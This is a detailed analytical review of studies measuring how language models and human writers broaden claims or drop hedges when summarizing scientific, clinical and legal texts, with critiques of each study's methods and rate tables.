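Peters and Chin-Yee published nine randomly selected examples of broadened claims, three for each type of shift, but did not count how many of the broadened claims overall contained hedges. None of the nine source passages hedges its claim with a word like "may" or "suggests", so the models had no such hedge to drop. In four of the nine examples, the model added "suggest" or "suggests".

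Nine examples are too few to estimate a rate. LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the claims in 71 of 80 restricted abstracts, but that figure does not show how many hedges it deleted. The study is not evidence that models strip out uncertainty, because it did not test whether they do.

### The abstract as the standard

The study treats the source text as correct, which Grawitch thinks is too strict because abstracts are so cautious. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, separately rate the strength of each article's main claim in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. However, the model generally rated the claim as weaker in the discussion than in the abstract or conclusion, except in the social sciences and humanities.

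Grawitch and Thelwall could both be right, since Grawitch is writing particularly about the social sciences, where Thelwall's pattern doesn't hold. A claim's strength is also not quite the same as its scope, and the ratings came from a single model. Still, most of the evidence for overgeneralization concerns medicine, where the ratings don't support the idea that abstracts are more cautious than the rest of the paper. If medical abstracts already claim more than the papers' discussion sections, a summary that broadens those claims adds to an existing overclaim.

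Grawitch makes a stronger point when he says that the study cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference. People dropped this limit when they passed the study on. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press text from Peters's own institution, states that models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. The study measured broader conclusions, which are not necessarily inaccurate, and the 73% comes from the prompt that warned against inaccuracies. With the plain prompt, the highest figure was 71%.

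Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify findings. But the comparison with experts covered 600 summaries, none of them from a Llama model.

### Newer models

No one seems to have published a replication with models from late 2025 or 2026. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 follow-up by Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, used ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but had them rate conclusions rather than write summaries. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same kinds of generalization did not reliably appear. He calls this anecdotal, and one article can't establish a rate, but the result is a reason not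 to assume that the 2025 figures still hold.

Such delays are common in academic work on AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a survey of the models that academic papers evaluate, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4 were still the two most common main models in papers from the first part of 2026. On an index of general capability, the gap between the models in these papers and the best available had almost tripled since 2023.

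Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) come closest to a current test in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They studied agents that search for documents, read them and write a long report with citations. They call a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence "smoothed" if some of the evidence supports it but it is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

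To measure this, Singha Roy and colleagues extract the main conclusions from each report and have two model agents search the documents it cites. One collects passages that support a conclusion, and the other collects passages that limit or contradict it. The pipeline then groups the passages by topic, and a model rates the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

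The share of conclusions at that level again varied greatly between systems. Across four sets of research questions, it was 25–27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 with web search and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were much rarer, making up at most 3% of Sol's conclusions and at most 9% of Opus's, but 22–35% of Gemini's.

These figures don't update the earlier ones, because an agent that combines dozens of documents has to reach its own conclusion, while a model that summarizes an abstract only has to repeat one. The standard is also stricter, since a conclusion can fail because of any document the report cites. Smoothing by definition includes only shifts toward stronger claims, so the scores don't show how often agents were too cautious. Some of the problem also arises before any summarizing. GPT-5.6 Luna, another of the OpenAI systems,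 opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

The ranking of companies also differs. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science because its summaries stayed closest to the originals. In the newer test, both OpenAI systems had much lower rates of smoothing than both Claude systems. The different task may explain the change in ranking, but the earlier recommendation is a poor guide to choosing a model for research reports.

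The newer study is closer to what a reader of digests faces, and it covers subjects outside medicine. But it doesn't separate scope from certainty, so it can't show how often agents dropped a hedge. In one example, an agent concluded that building images from discrete tokens, small units that a model predicts one after another, "appears more promising" than an approach based on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. In one paper, people had preferred the images from a token-based model, but that model scored lower than its Stable Diffusion rival on an automated test. Other documents cited in the agent's report showed that the conclusion held only under certain conditions. The agent hedged its claim with "appears" but left out those conditions.

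## Experiments that follow a single hedge from source to rewrite

Studies of scope don't show how often models remove the hedges themselves. Two studies from 2026 measure this more directly. Belem and colleagues tested mainly single sentences, and Du and colleagues tested whole clinical documents. Both found that models often raise certainty, but the rates they report for the same model sometimes differ tenfold, mostly because the two studies count different things.

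### Which of two texts sounds surer?

Belem and colleagues treat the expressed certainty of a text as a number, c, between 0 and 1. The change between a source and its rewrite is then:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

Their certainty distortion rate is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. They also report how often δ is positive (inflation) and how often it is negative.

The researchers have a model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly instead of estimating c for each one. It chooses one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B", with "No Clear Difference" in the middle. Model judges can favor a text because of its position, so the researchers run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. They record the weaker of the two answers if both runs pick the same text, and a tie if the runs contradict each other. Contradictions occurred in 7–13%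 of the science paraphrases, depending on the model that wrote them, and in 10–18% of the news rewrites.

To check the judge, 129 people compared 240 of the same pairs, with roughly 11 people rating each pair. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The average person's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the mean rating of the others, while the judge's had a correlation of 0.47. The judge therefore matches the group's average better than a typical person does, but that average comes from people who agreed only weakly. All the pairs came from scientific findings, so the check provides little evidence of how well the judge handles radiology.

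A second check used pairs in which the researchers had changed the level of certainty. With an earlier version of its instructions, the judge detected 99 of 100 decreases and 91 of 100 increases. It did worse on 100 pairs meant to sound equally certain. It rated 62 as ties and gave contradictory answers on 25, which the main study would also count as ties. It found a change in the other 13, an increase in 9 and a decrease in 4.

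Judging by those 13 pairs, a distortion rate of around 10% could be mostly noise. But models wrote those pairs too, so some may really have differed a little, and the final instructions may have produced fewer false alarms. Noise can't explain rates of 50% or more, but it makes the lowest rates hard to interpret.

### What five models did to single sentences

The science texts were 397 one-sentence findings from fields such as biology, psychology and computer science. Models either paraphrased each finding or rewrote it as a New York Times journalist might. The medical texts were 800 sentences from radiology reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Models either paraphrased these or simplified them for a patient.

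The table gives the percentage of rewrites in which certainty changed in either direction. The last two columns show the number of increases per decrease.

| Model | Science paraphrase | Science as news | Radiology paraphrase | Radiology simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, radiology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
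| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

These are mostly small, cheap models, though larger ones from the same companies also changed certainty in 46–70% of news rewrites.

Belem and colleagues report that most models are 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. This is true of Claude, Gemini and Qwen. GPT-5.4 nano and LLaMA raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science. On radiology, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while LLaMA lowered it more often than it raised it.

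LLaMA's exception may depend on how certainty was scored. When the researchers rescored the radiology paraphrases with a classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' ratings, LLaMA raised certainty in 11.8% and lowered it in 1.2%. The classifier did worse than the original scoring method in their tests, but the exception isn't secure if changing the method reverses it. Under both methods, distortion was more common in science than in radiology, although the classifier's rates were lower throughout.

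Plain paraphrasing of science is closer to balanced than the ratios in the table suggest, because those combine paraphrasing with news rewriting. Averaged over the five models, paraphrasing raised certainty in 26.7% of findings and lowered it in about 24%. News rewriting raised it in 39.7% and lowered it in about 25%. Asking for a news style therefore added 13 percentage points of inflation and almost no deflation. (Human-written news versions of the same findings changed certainty less often by the same judge, in 23.9% of cases.)

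The judge counts other kinds of inflation besides lost hedges in the distortion rate. One finding stated that workplace culture and peer influence "appears to be" an important factor in antibiotic decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the decision to prescribe antibiotics "is heavily influenced" by them, which drops the hedge and also makes the effect sound bigger. Another source stated that studies "provide evidence" that treatment with growth factors can make certain amputation wounds regenerate. It had no "may" to delete, but Claude's news version began "Scientists have discovered", which presents the result as settled.

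Differences between the prompts may explain part of the gap between science and medicine. The science paraphrase prompt required models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which pushes them to replace the hedge along with the rest of the wording. The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such rule, and the simplification prompt required models to preserve all clinical information. Belem and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models were trained on similar scientific claims but have no prior information about a particular patient. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

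### Hedged sentences and confident ones

An average over all sentences understates the risk that a hedged sentence will become more certain. A rewrite can hardly make an already certain sentence sound more certain, or a heavily hedged one less certain. Similarly, only a restricted conclusion could be widened in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. Belem and colleagues therefore ranked the sources by certainty and compared the least certain quarter with the most certain quarter.

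In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings. The models lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most certain ones. In radiology, the figures were 25–30% raised and under 16% lowered. LLaMA was again the exception, lowering the certainty of confident texts at least as often as it raised the certainty of doubtful ones.

The two groups are the same size, so the imbalance can't be due only to how much room the findings had to change in certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini also raised certainty in about 20% of the science findings that were already confident. Gemini changed "We show" to "Our analysis proves" in one paraphrase about the effects of a single meal.

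Radiology reports normally contain many more confident sentences than doubtful ones, so the overall rates in the table would be lower in a natural sample. The 25–30% figure is more useful to someone worried about lost hedges.

### Most of the changes were slight

According to the paper's abstract, certainty distortion affects up to 75% of outputs. That is Gemini's rate for news rewriting, and it includes every change the judge could detect. If only the answers "Clearly A" and "Clearly B" count, the rates for news rewriting fall from 44–75% to 4–16%. Four of the five models still made 1.4 to 1.8 times as many clear increases in certainty as clear decreases.

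Some of the smaller changes are debatable. In one source, a strong social media presence "may be" more important to a modeling career than a contract with a top agency, and a rewrite changed this to "can matter more". In a preliminary comparison, the judge rated the rewrite as more certain than the source, while an older classifier rated it as less certain. Many readers would notice no difference. A change from "may" to "is" seems much more likely to affect what someone does, but the headline rate counts both changes equally.

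Shortening explains some of the inflation of certainty, as one would expect if models save words by cutting qualifiers. But several models still raised certainty in about 45–55% of the news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

### Whole abstracts and whole reports

Because people usually give a model more than one sentence, Belem and colleagues repeated the test on 500 academic abstracts, which models either rephrased or summarized in one sentence, and on the findings sections of 800 radiology reports. The judge now had to find the same claim in both texts before comparing how certain each version sounded. It was supposed to skip content that the model had invented.

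Models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the matched claims from abstracts. They made 3 to 11 increases for every decrease, which is far more one-sided than for single sentences. In the radiology reports, models changed the certainty of only 2–5% of sentences, with 0.9 to 4.6 increases for every decrease.

The evidence for these rates is weaker. No one compared this version of the judge with human ratings. The researchers tested it on 160 radiology pairs with known shifts, and its ratings generally matched the intended direction, but they used the same pairs to improve its instructions. They had no such test for abstracts. The study's most lopsided ratios are therefore provisional, because they come from its least tested measurement.

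Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 3.4% of sentences in the larger test of radiology reports, but most of those sentences had no hedge to lose. If these reports were as long as those in the single-sentence test, about six sentences each, the model changed roughly one sentence for every five reports. Each report in the larger test had at least one uncertain sentence. If each had exactly one, and all the changes fell there, the model changed about a fifth of the uncertain sentences, which is in line with its results on single sentences.

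### Matching each hedge to its diagnosis

Du and colleagues assembled 1,200 clinical documents, 200 each of six kinds, including discharge diagnoses, radiology impressions and pathology reports. A program searched the documents for words and phrases that mark a level of certainty and linked each to the condition it modifies. The program used fixed rules rather than a language model so that language models would not be tested on labels that a language model had written. It produced 9,184 pairs of phrase and condition, each assigned to one of five levels of certainty.

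| Level | Examples of cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may be", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

Three models then wrote two versions of every document, a short handoff summary for the next clinician and a plain-language revision for the patient. Five metrics describe the result:

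- **Target retained:** the share of all pairs whose condition appears in the model's version.
- **Uncertainty retained:** of those, the share that stay at the same level.
- **Certainty assertion:** the share of retained pairs in which the cue has gone and the condition is stated as definite.
- **Partial certainty:** the share of retained pairs that move toward certainty but keep some doubt.
- **Over-hedging:** the share of retained pairs that move away from certainty.

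The table shows the results with ordinary prompts, in percent. The last column is the share of all original pairs that arrive intact, calculated by multiplying the first two columns.

| Model and task | Target retained | Same level | Stated as definite | Partly more certain | More hedged | Intact, of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, summary | 55.3 | 43.3 | 41.9 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 23.9 |
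| Gemini 2.5 Flash, summary | 50.0 | 45.6 | 38.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 22.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, summary | 53.4 | 44.4 | 37.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 23.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, revision | 32.8 | 33.6 | 45.0 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revision | 46.5 | 39.0 | 42.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 18.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, revision | 48.1 | 37.8 | 42.8 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 18.2 |

Gemini's summaries kept 49.99% of the conditions, and the right level of certainty for 45.55% of those. About 23 of every 100 original pairs therefore kept both (0.4999 × 0.4555 ≈ 0.228). Another 50 disappeared, about 19 became definite statements, and 3 or 4 moved to a different level of doubt.

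That leaves 4 or 5 pairs out of 100 unexplained. The four outcomes for retained pairs should add up to 100%, but they total 91% for Gemini's summaries and 84% for Claude's revisions. The paper doesn't say what happened to the rest.

The 50 missing pairs aren't necessarily errors. The documents averaged 572 words, and a handoff summary has to omit some details, such as the absence of a fever. The 19 that became definite are more worrying, because the model included the condition but, on this measure, misreported how sure the doctor was.

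When these models changed the level of a condition, they rarely added doubt. Over-hedging never exceeded 2.3% of retained pairs. The changes were much more one-sided than those for Belem and colleagues' single sentences.

The problem would not show up in the usual automatic scores. Du and colleagues also computed BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and it was between 82% and 85% for all six combinations.

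### Problems with the scale and the labels

Over a third of the pairs are plain negations, such as "no pneumonia". They belong in a study of whether models preserve what a doctor wrote, but they aren't hedges. The benchmark's results are often read as rates of lost uncertainty, but the paper doesn't report them separately for each level of certainty, so it doesn't show what happened to "possible" and "likely" alone.

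Negations also make the main error hard to interpret. If a model deletes the "no" from "no pneumonia", it reverses the diagnosis, which is far worse than overstating a possibility. A model might instead tell a patient "we didn't find pneumonia", which is correct but contains none of the nine negation cues on the researchers' list. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers assigned a level to the model's wording. If they searched for the same cues, they could have counted that sentence as a definite claim of pneumonia. This miscounting would affect plain-language revisions most, and those revisions do have the higher rates of certainty assertion.

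The scale also has no level for a condition that is certainly present. It runs from certainly absent, through probable and possible, to a mere question. A change from "possible pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" therefore counts as a move toward certainty, even though it makes the disease sound less likely.

Some of the labels are wrong. Two of the researchers, both with medical backgrounds, checked 891 pairs and judged 82% of them correct on average, with moderate agreement. A model that preserved everything could still lose points on many of the remaining 18%. "Possible" and "could be" appear on the cue lists for two different levels, so a model could copy either term exactly and perhaps still be marked as having changed its level.

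Adjacent levels are hard to separate. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the definitions and 500 short snippets, it matched their labels 78% of the time. It did best on "certainly absent" and worst on "possibly present". Because the labels contain errors, 78% may be close to the best possible score.

These flaws all affect the exact percentages, but they don't easily explain why over-hedging is so rare, unless the scoring also misses hedges that aren't on its list of cues. For example, it could miss the hedge in a patient version that reads "there's a chance this is pneumonia", because "there's a chance" is not on the list.

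### Why the two studies' rates differ so much

Both studies tested Claude Haiku 4.5, so differences between models can't explain why their results differ. When it simplified single radiology sentences for patients, Belem and colleagues' judge detected a change in certainty in 20% of them, including decreases. When it rewrote clinical documents for patients in Du and colleagues' study, 45% of the conditions it kept became definite and 34% stayed at the same level of certainty.

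The studies differ most in their denominators. Every pair in the clinical benchmark starts with a cue that the model could lose, whereas half of the single radiology sentences and most of those in the whole reports were already confident. A fairer comparison uses only the doubtful sentences. Models raised certainty in 25–30% of these, which is much closer to the 38–45% of retained conditions that became definite.

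Several things could account for the rest. A handoff summary has to compress a document of several hundred words, while someone simplifying a single sentence has nothing to cut. The judge compares the overall impression of two texts and rates many pairs as ties, while the clinical benchmark requires an exact match on a five-point scale. The benchmark's handling of negations and unlisted wording probably raises its rate further. Du and colleagues also used a temperature of 0, which increased distortion when Belem and colleagues tried it on scientific text.

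The two studies suggest that when these models keep an uncertain clinical statement in a rewrite, they make it sound more certain roughly 25% to 40% of the time. The rate seems more likely to be near 25% when they lightly rewrite a sentence. It may be higher when they summarize heavily, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the benchmark with the less reliable labels.

### An earlier attempt to label every kind of uncertainty

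Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, studied the same problem with an older model, GPT-4. They collected 150 articles of 600–700 words from the education news site Education Week and a self-improvement blog, and had the model summarize each in at most 200 words. They knew of no earlier work on how linguistic uncertainty carries over from an article to its summary.

They had GPT-4 tag every uncertain expression in both texts by grammatical form and by meaning. The five meanings included ordinary doubt ("it may be raining"), reported belief, investigation and conditions ("if it rains, we'll stay in"). Two linguists reviewed 15 of the articles and found that only 58.8% of the tagged elements were correct. With the linguists' corrections and explanations in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 100% on those same 15 articles, but was 80.4% on two new ones.

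That is close to the 82% that Du and colleagues got from fixed rules. Finding the uncertain words and deciding what they modify is hard enough to limit any study that depends on it. Belem and colleagues' comparison of whole sentences avoids this step, but it can't show which word made the difference.

### A case in which formal hedges became more frequent

Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, used a small Qwen2 model to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on medical topics. Formal hedges, such as the Japanese for "probably" and "it is considered that", made up a larger share of the words in the summaries than in the transcripts, which doesn't fit a simple account of summarizers dropping hedges.

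Conversational hedges, such as "might", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell much more, from about 46 per 1,000 words to 9, and the total fell too. Words on a standard list of tentative terms and on the matching list of terms expressing certainty both became less frequent. Wake and colleagues conclude that summarizing didn't simply make the transcripts more assertive.

Much of this probably reflects the difference between speech and writing. People use "kind of" as filler when they talk, and removing it doesn't necessarily make a medical claim stronger. The rates are also per word, so a summary a tenth as long as the transcript could use formal hedges at twice the rate and still contain only a fifth as many. Because the counts don't link hedges to claims, they can't show whether the model kept a particular "probably" or added a new one elsewhere.

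The study does show that a summary can lose signs of unreliability even when word counts don't show more certain language. Another model classified each video as accurate or as containing harmful misinformation. It misclassified only 1 of the 64 misleading videos as accurate when given the full transcripts, but 32 when given the summaries. Part of that change reflects a general shift toward classifying videos as accurate, since the number of accurate videos it wrongly rejected also fell, from 6 of 10 to 2. Still, it performed clearly worse overall with the summaries. The summaries had fewer emotional and conversational expressions and a higher share of institutional and technical terms, which may have made poor advice look respectable.

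Wake and colleagues also tried extracting medical sentences verbatim. This did not significantly change the rate of hedges, as one would expect, since copying preserves wording. But in the eight videos they checked by hand, the extraction found only 23% of the medically relevant sentences, so any caveats in the rest were left out.

### Law and other kinds of text

Belem and colleagues note that their test has yet to be tried in law and finance. Their news task doesn't extend it to journalism, because each source was a scientific finding. The two legal studies below evaluate summaries in other ways.

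*AugAbEx* (2025) converts expert summaries of court judgments into summaries made of sentences from the judgment itself. It scores them partly by the number of legal entities they contain and the share of the expert summary's legal provisions they keep. A summary could score perfectly on both measures while changing "the defendant may have known" to "the defendant knew".

In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a legal expert read model-written summaries of court rulings. The models usually identified the subject of the case and the decision, but they often left out key arguments and statutes that had influenced the outcome. One summary contradicted itself about whether the Supreme Court had dismissed the case. The expert's review doesn't cover how models treat a court's expressions of doubt.

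Either of the 2026 methods could be adapted to such texts with some work. Du and colleagues refined their list of cues with a linguist and a clinician. The list includes the question mark that doctors use for an open query, but not "allegedly" or the "we assess" that disappeared from the public version of the Iraq estimate. Belem and colleagues' judge needs no list, but they validated it only for pairs that express the same underlying claim and caution that other uses would need separate validation.

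## People and models summarizing the same material

Two studies compare how people and models handled the same scientific findings, and in both the models changed the claims more often. In one, model summaries had broad conclusions much more often than expert-written summaries did. In the other, models changed the certainty of findings about two to three times as often as science journalists did. Neither study gave people and models the same instructions. In several other comparisons, models did as well as people or better, but those mostly rated qualities such as readability and completeness, which are weak evidence of whether hedges were kept.

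### Expert digests of 100 medical articles

NEJM Journal Watch, now called NEJM Clinician, is a digest in which medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 full-length reports of clinical studies that the digest had covered and had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize them too. They used a simple prompt requesting a summary, adapted slightly to match the digest's format.

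The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they had a broad conclusion, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference. The experts' odds of a broad conclusion work out to about 1.35 times the articles' (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.4). The models' odds were 4.85 times the experts' (interval 3.06 to 7.70).

The odds ratio of 4.85 compares odds, so broad conclusions weren't necessarily almost five times as common in the model summaries. If 10% of the experts' summaries had one, 35% of the models' would. If 50% did, 83% of the models' would, which is less than twice as many.

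The paper gives the raw shares only in a chart. The medical abstracts in the same study allow a rough estimate, since they came from the same four journals and 20% of them had a broad conclusion. If 20% of the full articles did too, the odds ratios imply that about 25% of the experts' summaries and 62% of the models' summaries had one, a share two and a half times as large for the models. The models' figure may be slightly too high, because the regression compares summaries of the same article, which tends to give a larger odds ratio than comparing overall percentages.

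The table applies the same assumption to each set of 100 model summaries.

| Model | Odds ratio against the experts | Estimated share with a broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Journal Watch experts | 1 | 25% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, through its programming interface | 2.1 | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4, first run | 3.5 | 54% |
| ChatGPT-4, second run | 3.2 | 52% |
| ChatGPT-4, third run | 6.5 | 68% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 | 85% |
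| DeepSeek | 29 | 91% |

ChatGPT-4 ran on GPT-4 Turbo when the study began, so two-thirds of the summaries behind the 4.85 come from one model or close versions of it. Its three runs on the same articles gave odds ratios from 3.2 to 6.5, so differences of that size between other rows are weak evidence. The result for GPT-4 Turbo through its programming interface is also weaker than the paper suggests, because its p-value of 0.017 is above the 0.0125 threshold that the methods section sets for this comparison.

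Peters and Chin-Yee did not compare the experts with the five models that produced the fewest broad summaries of medical abstracts (the three Claude models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and ChatGPT-4.5), or with LLaMA 3.3 70B, which produced the most. The three they did compare, widely used models of 2024 and early 2025, generalized more than the expert digest writers. A more restrained model might have come much closer to the experts.

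### Would press offices have been a fairer match?

Journal Watch is a demanding standard because its writers know the field and its readers may change a prescription based on what they read. The models had no information about the audience and no instruction to write as an expert. Grawitch argues that part of the gap therefore comes from comparing two different genres, general-purpose summaries and a narrow digest for clinicians.

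The coding scheme could add to this mismatch. If Journal Watch writers report results in the past tense, as the medical journals tend to, their conclusions will usually count as restricted, however widely they think a finding applies.

Even so, the comparison is the right one for a doctor who replaces a digest like Journal Watch with a chatbot. The doctor would read broader conclusions about the same trials, and whether the digest's conclusions were narrower because of house style or expertise would make little practical difference.

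Press officers and journalists are a better comparison than Journal Watch for readers who would otherwise have read a newspaper. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that their result covers only one kind of human writer, and that university media offices may have stronger incentives to hype research than Journal Watch does. But comparing a press release with a plain model summary would again mix the effect of the writer with the effect of the task, since only the press officer was trying to attract coverage. In a fair test, the model would also write a press release.

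Models might exaggerate less than press officers in some ways. Sumner and colleagues found that 40% of university press releases gave more direct advice than the journal article did. With the plain prompt, none of the four older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested turned a description into a recommendation in more than 6 of 200 summaries. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Sumner's team also counted existing advice that became more direct. Still, a gap this large makes it hard to assume that models exaggerate more than people in every respect.

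### Human and model versions of science news

Belem and colleagues compare how often people and models change the certainty of scientific findings. They asked models to rewrite findings from a collection that pairs each one with a sentence from a real news story. Their usual judge, GPT-5.4 mini, detected a change in certainty in 23.9% of the human-written news sentences, compared with 44.3% to 75.3% of the news rewrites by the five main models.

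The paper doesn't report how often the journalists raised certainty, but it can't have been in more than 23.9% of cases, the total for changes in either direction. The table compares this limit with the figures, in percent, for the eight models where the paper gives the direction of change in news rewriting.

| Writer | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 23.9 | At most 23.9 | At most 23.9 |
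| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 23.2 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 15.1 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 15.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 49.6 | 25.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 48.6 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 49.9 | 19.6 |

The Claude and Gemini models raised certainty more often than the journalists did, even if all the journalists' changes to certainty were increases. The OpenAI models may not have raised it more often than the journalists. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. If more than about 63% of the journalists' changes were increases, the journalists raised certainty more often than GPT-5.4 did.

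The judge is also an OpenAI model, but bias probably doesn't explain the low rates for OpenAI's models, because the older classifier trained on Wührl and colleagues' ratings also found the fewest changes in GPT-5.4 mini's rewrites.

The measured rate at which journalists distort certainty depends heavily on the method. Wührl and colleagues' raters, who scored each text separately, found a change in 60% of pairs, compared with 23.9% here. The 23.9% is useful only for comparison with model figures from the same judge.

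The gap was also measured only with that judge at its most sensitive setting. With the older classifier, the models' rates for news rewriting fall to between 27% and 42%, and they fall further when only the judge's clear changes are counted. Belem and colleagues give no human figure for either measure, so the gap might shrink or disappear under a stricter standard.

The selection of news sentences probably favored the journalists. Belem and colleagues kept only pairs that people had scored at least 4 out of 5 for how well the two texts matched. This suits a comparison of two versions of the same claim, but it removes news sentences that differed greatly from the paper. The models' rewrites did not have to pass the same test, though perhaps most would have, since they were close in meaning to their sources by an automatic measure.

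The journalists and models also worked under different conditions. A journalist may have had the whole paper, the press release, an interview and an editor, whereas each model saw only one sentence. This could affect the comparison in either direction. A journalist who put "may" in the next sentence, or who knew of a second study that supported the finding, would look less faithful than she was. But she could also quote the paper or reuse its wording, which would preserve its level of certainty even if she took no special care to do so.

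Belem and colleagues describe the human figure as a check on magnitude rather than a controlled comparison. Still, in these findings most of the models changed certainty much more often than the journalists whose style they were supposed to imitate, which counts against the idea that models only reproduce what science journalists do.

### Comparisons in which models did as well or better

Cochrane reviews combine the evidence on medical treatments, and each comes with a plain-language summary for readers without medical training. *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) is a blinded, randomized trial comparing 18 published summaries with 18 from ChatGPT-4o. *ReLay* (2026), a study of personalized plain-language summaries, cites the trial as evidence that model-written summaries can be non-inferior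 to human ones, and occasionally better, on readability, informativeness and adherence to guidelines. Non-inferior means not worse by more than a margin the researchers consider acceptable.

The model did well, but the human standard was modest. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues note that Cochrane's published summaries are generally hard to read and don't consistently follow its own guidelines. The outcomes could also miss lost hedges, because a summary could be readable and informative while stating that a treatment works when the review found only that it may work. Ratings of adherence to guidelines might catch some of these cases, depending on what the raters checked.

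Models also did well with patient records. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated a model's summaries of simulated primary care records better than clinician-written ones at not leaving out important information. More of them would have accepted the model's summaries for clinical use without edits. They thought inaccuracies were rare in both.

The model's summaries had a different weakness, in that they more often included superfluous information. Clinicians agreed that a summary had none in 91.9% of cases when a clinician had written it, but in only 40.5% when the model had. The extra length could be a reasonable tradeoff if it leaves more room for caveats, but a longer summary could still include a diagnosis and drop the word "possible" from it.

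The result is also a reason to include a human baseline in studies of clinical text. Du and colleagues had no summaries by clinicians to compare with their models' summaries, and a busy doctor writing a handoff note might leave out just as many conditions.

Earlier comparisons gave mixed results, and all involved models that companies have since replaced. Van Veen and colleagues (2024) found that clinical summaries from versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 adapted to the task were "preferable to human summaries in terms of completeness and correctness". Peters and Chin-Yee present their result as a challenge to this, but the two findings are compatible because a summary can include every important fact and still state the conclusion more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee also mostly used their models as an ordinary user would, rather than adapting them to the task.

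Other early work was less favorable to models. Peters and Chin-Yee cite, as evidence of models' shortcomings, a document summarization trial by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, a government regulator. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, describes work by Tang and colleagues in which models summarizing medical evidence sometimes overstated results and sometimes made them ambiguous. Averaging such errors could make the summaries look balanced even if many of them misled readers.

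### Why a preferred summary may not be a more faithful one

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) disputes the view that models now summarize better than people. The evidence for that view is that readers tend to prefer model summaries, model judges score them higher, and they contain fewer hallucinations than human-written ones. The paper objects that model judges can be biased, for example toward their own output.

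Its objection to the hallucination counts is more relevant to hedges. People often add outside information on purpose, to give context, while models more often make it up. A count that treats both as errors makes the human writers look worse than they are. The BBC journalist who correctly added "2016" to a summary about the London mayoral election would be counted as making an error, and so would a science writer who dropped a "may" because a later trial had settled the question. Comparing the summary with its source can't show whether she dropped the word for that reason or out of carelessness.

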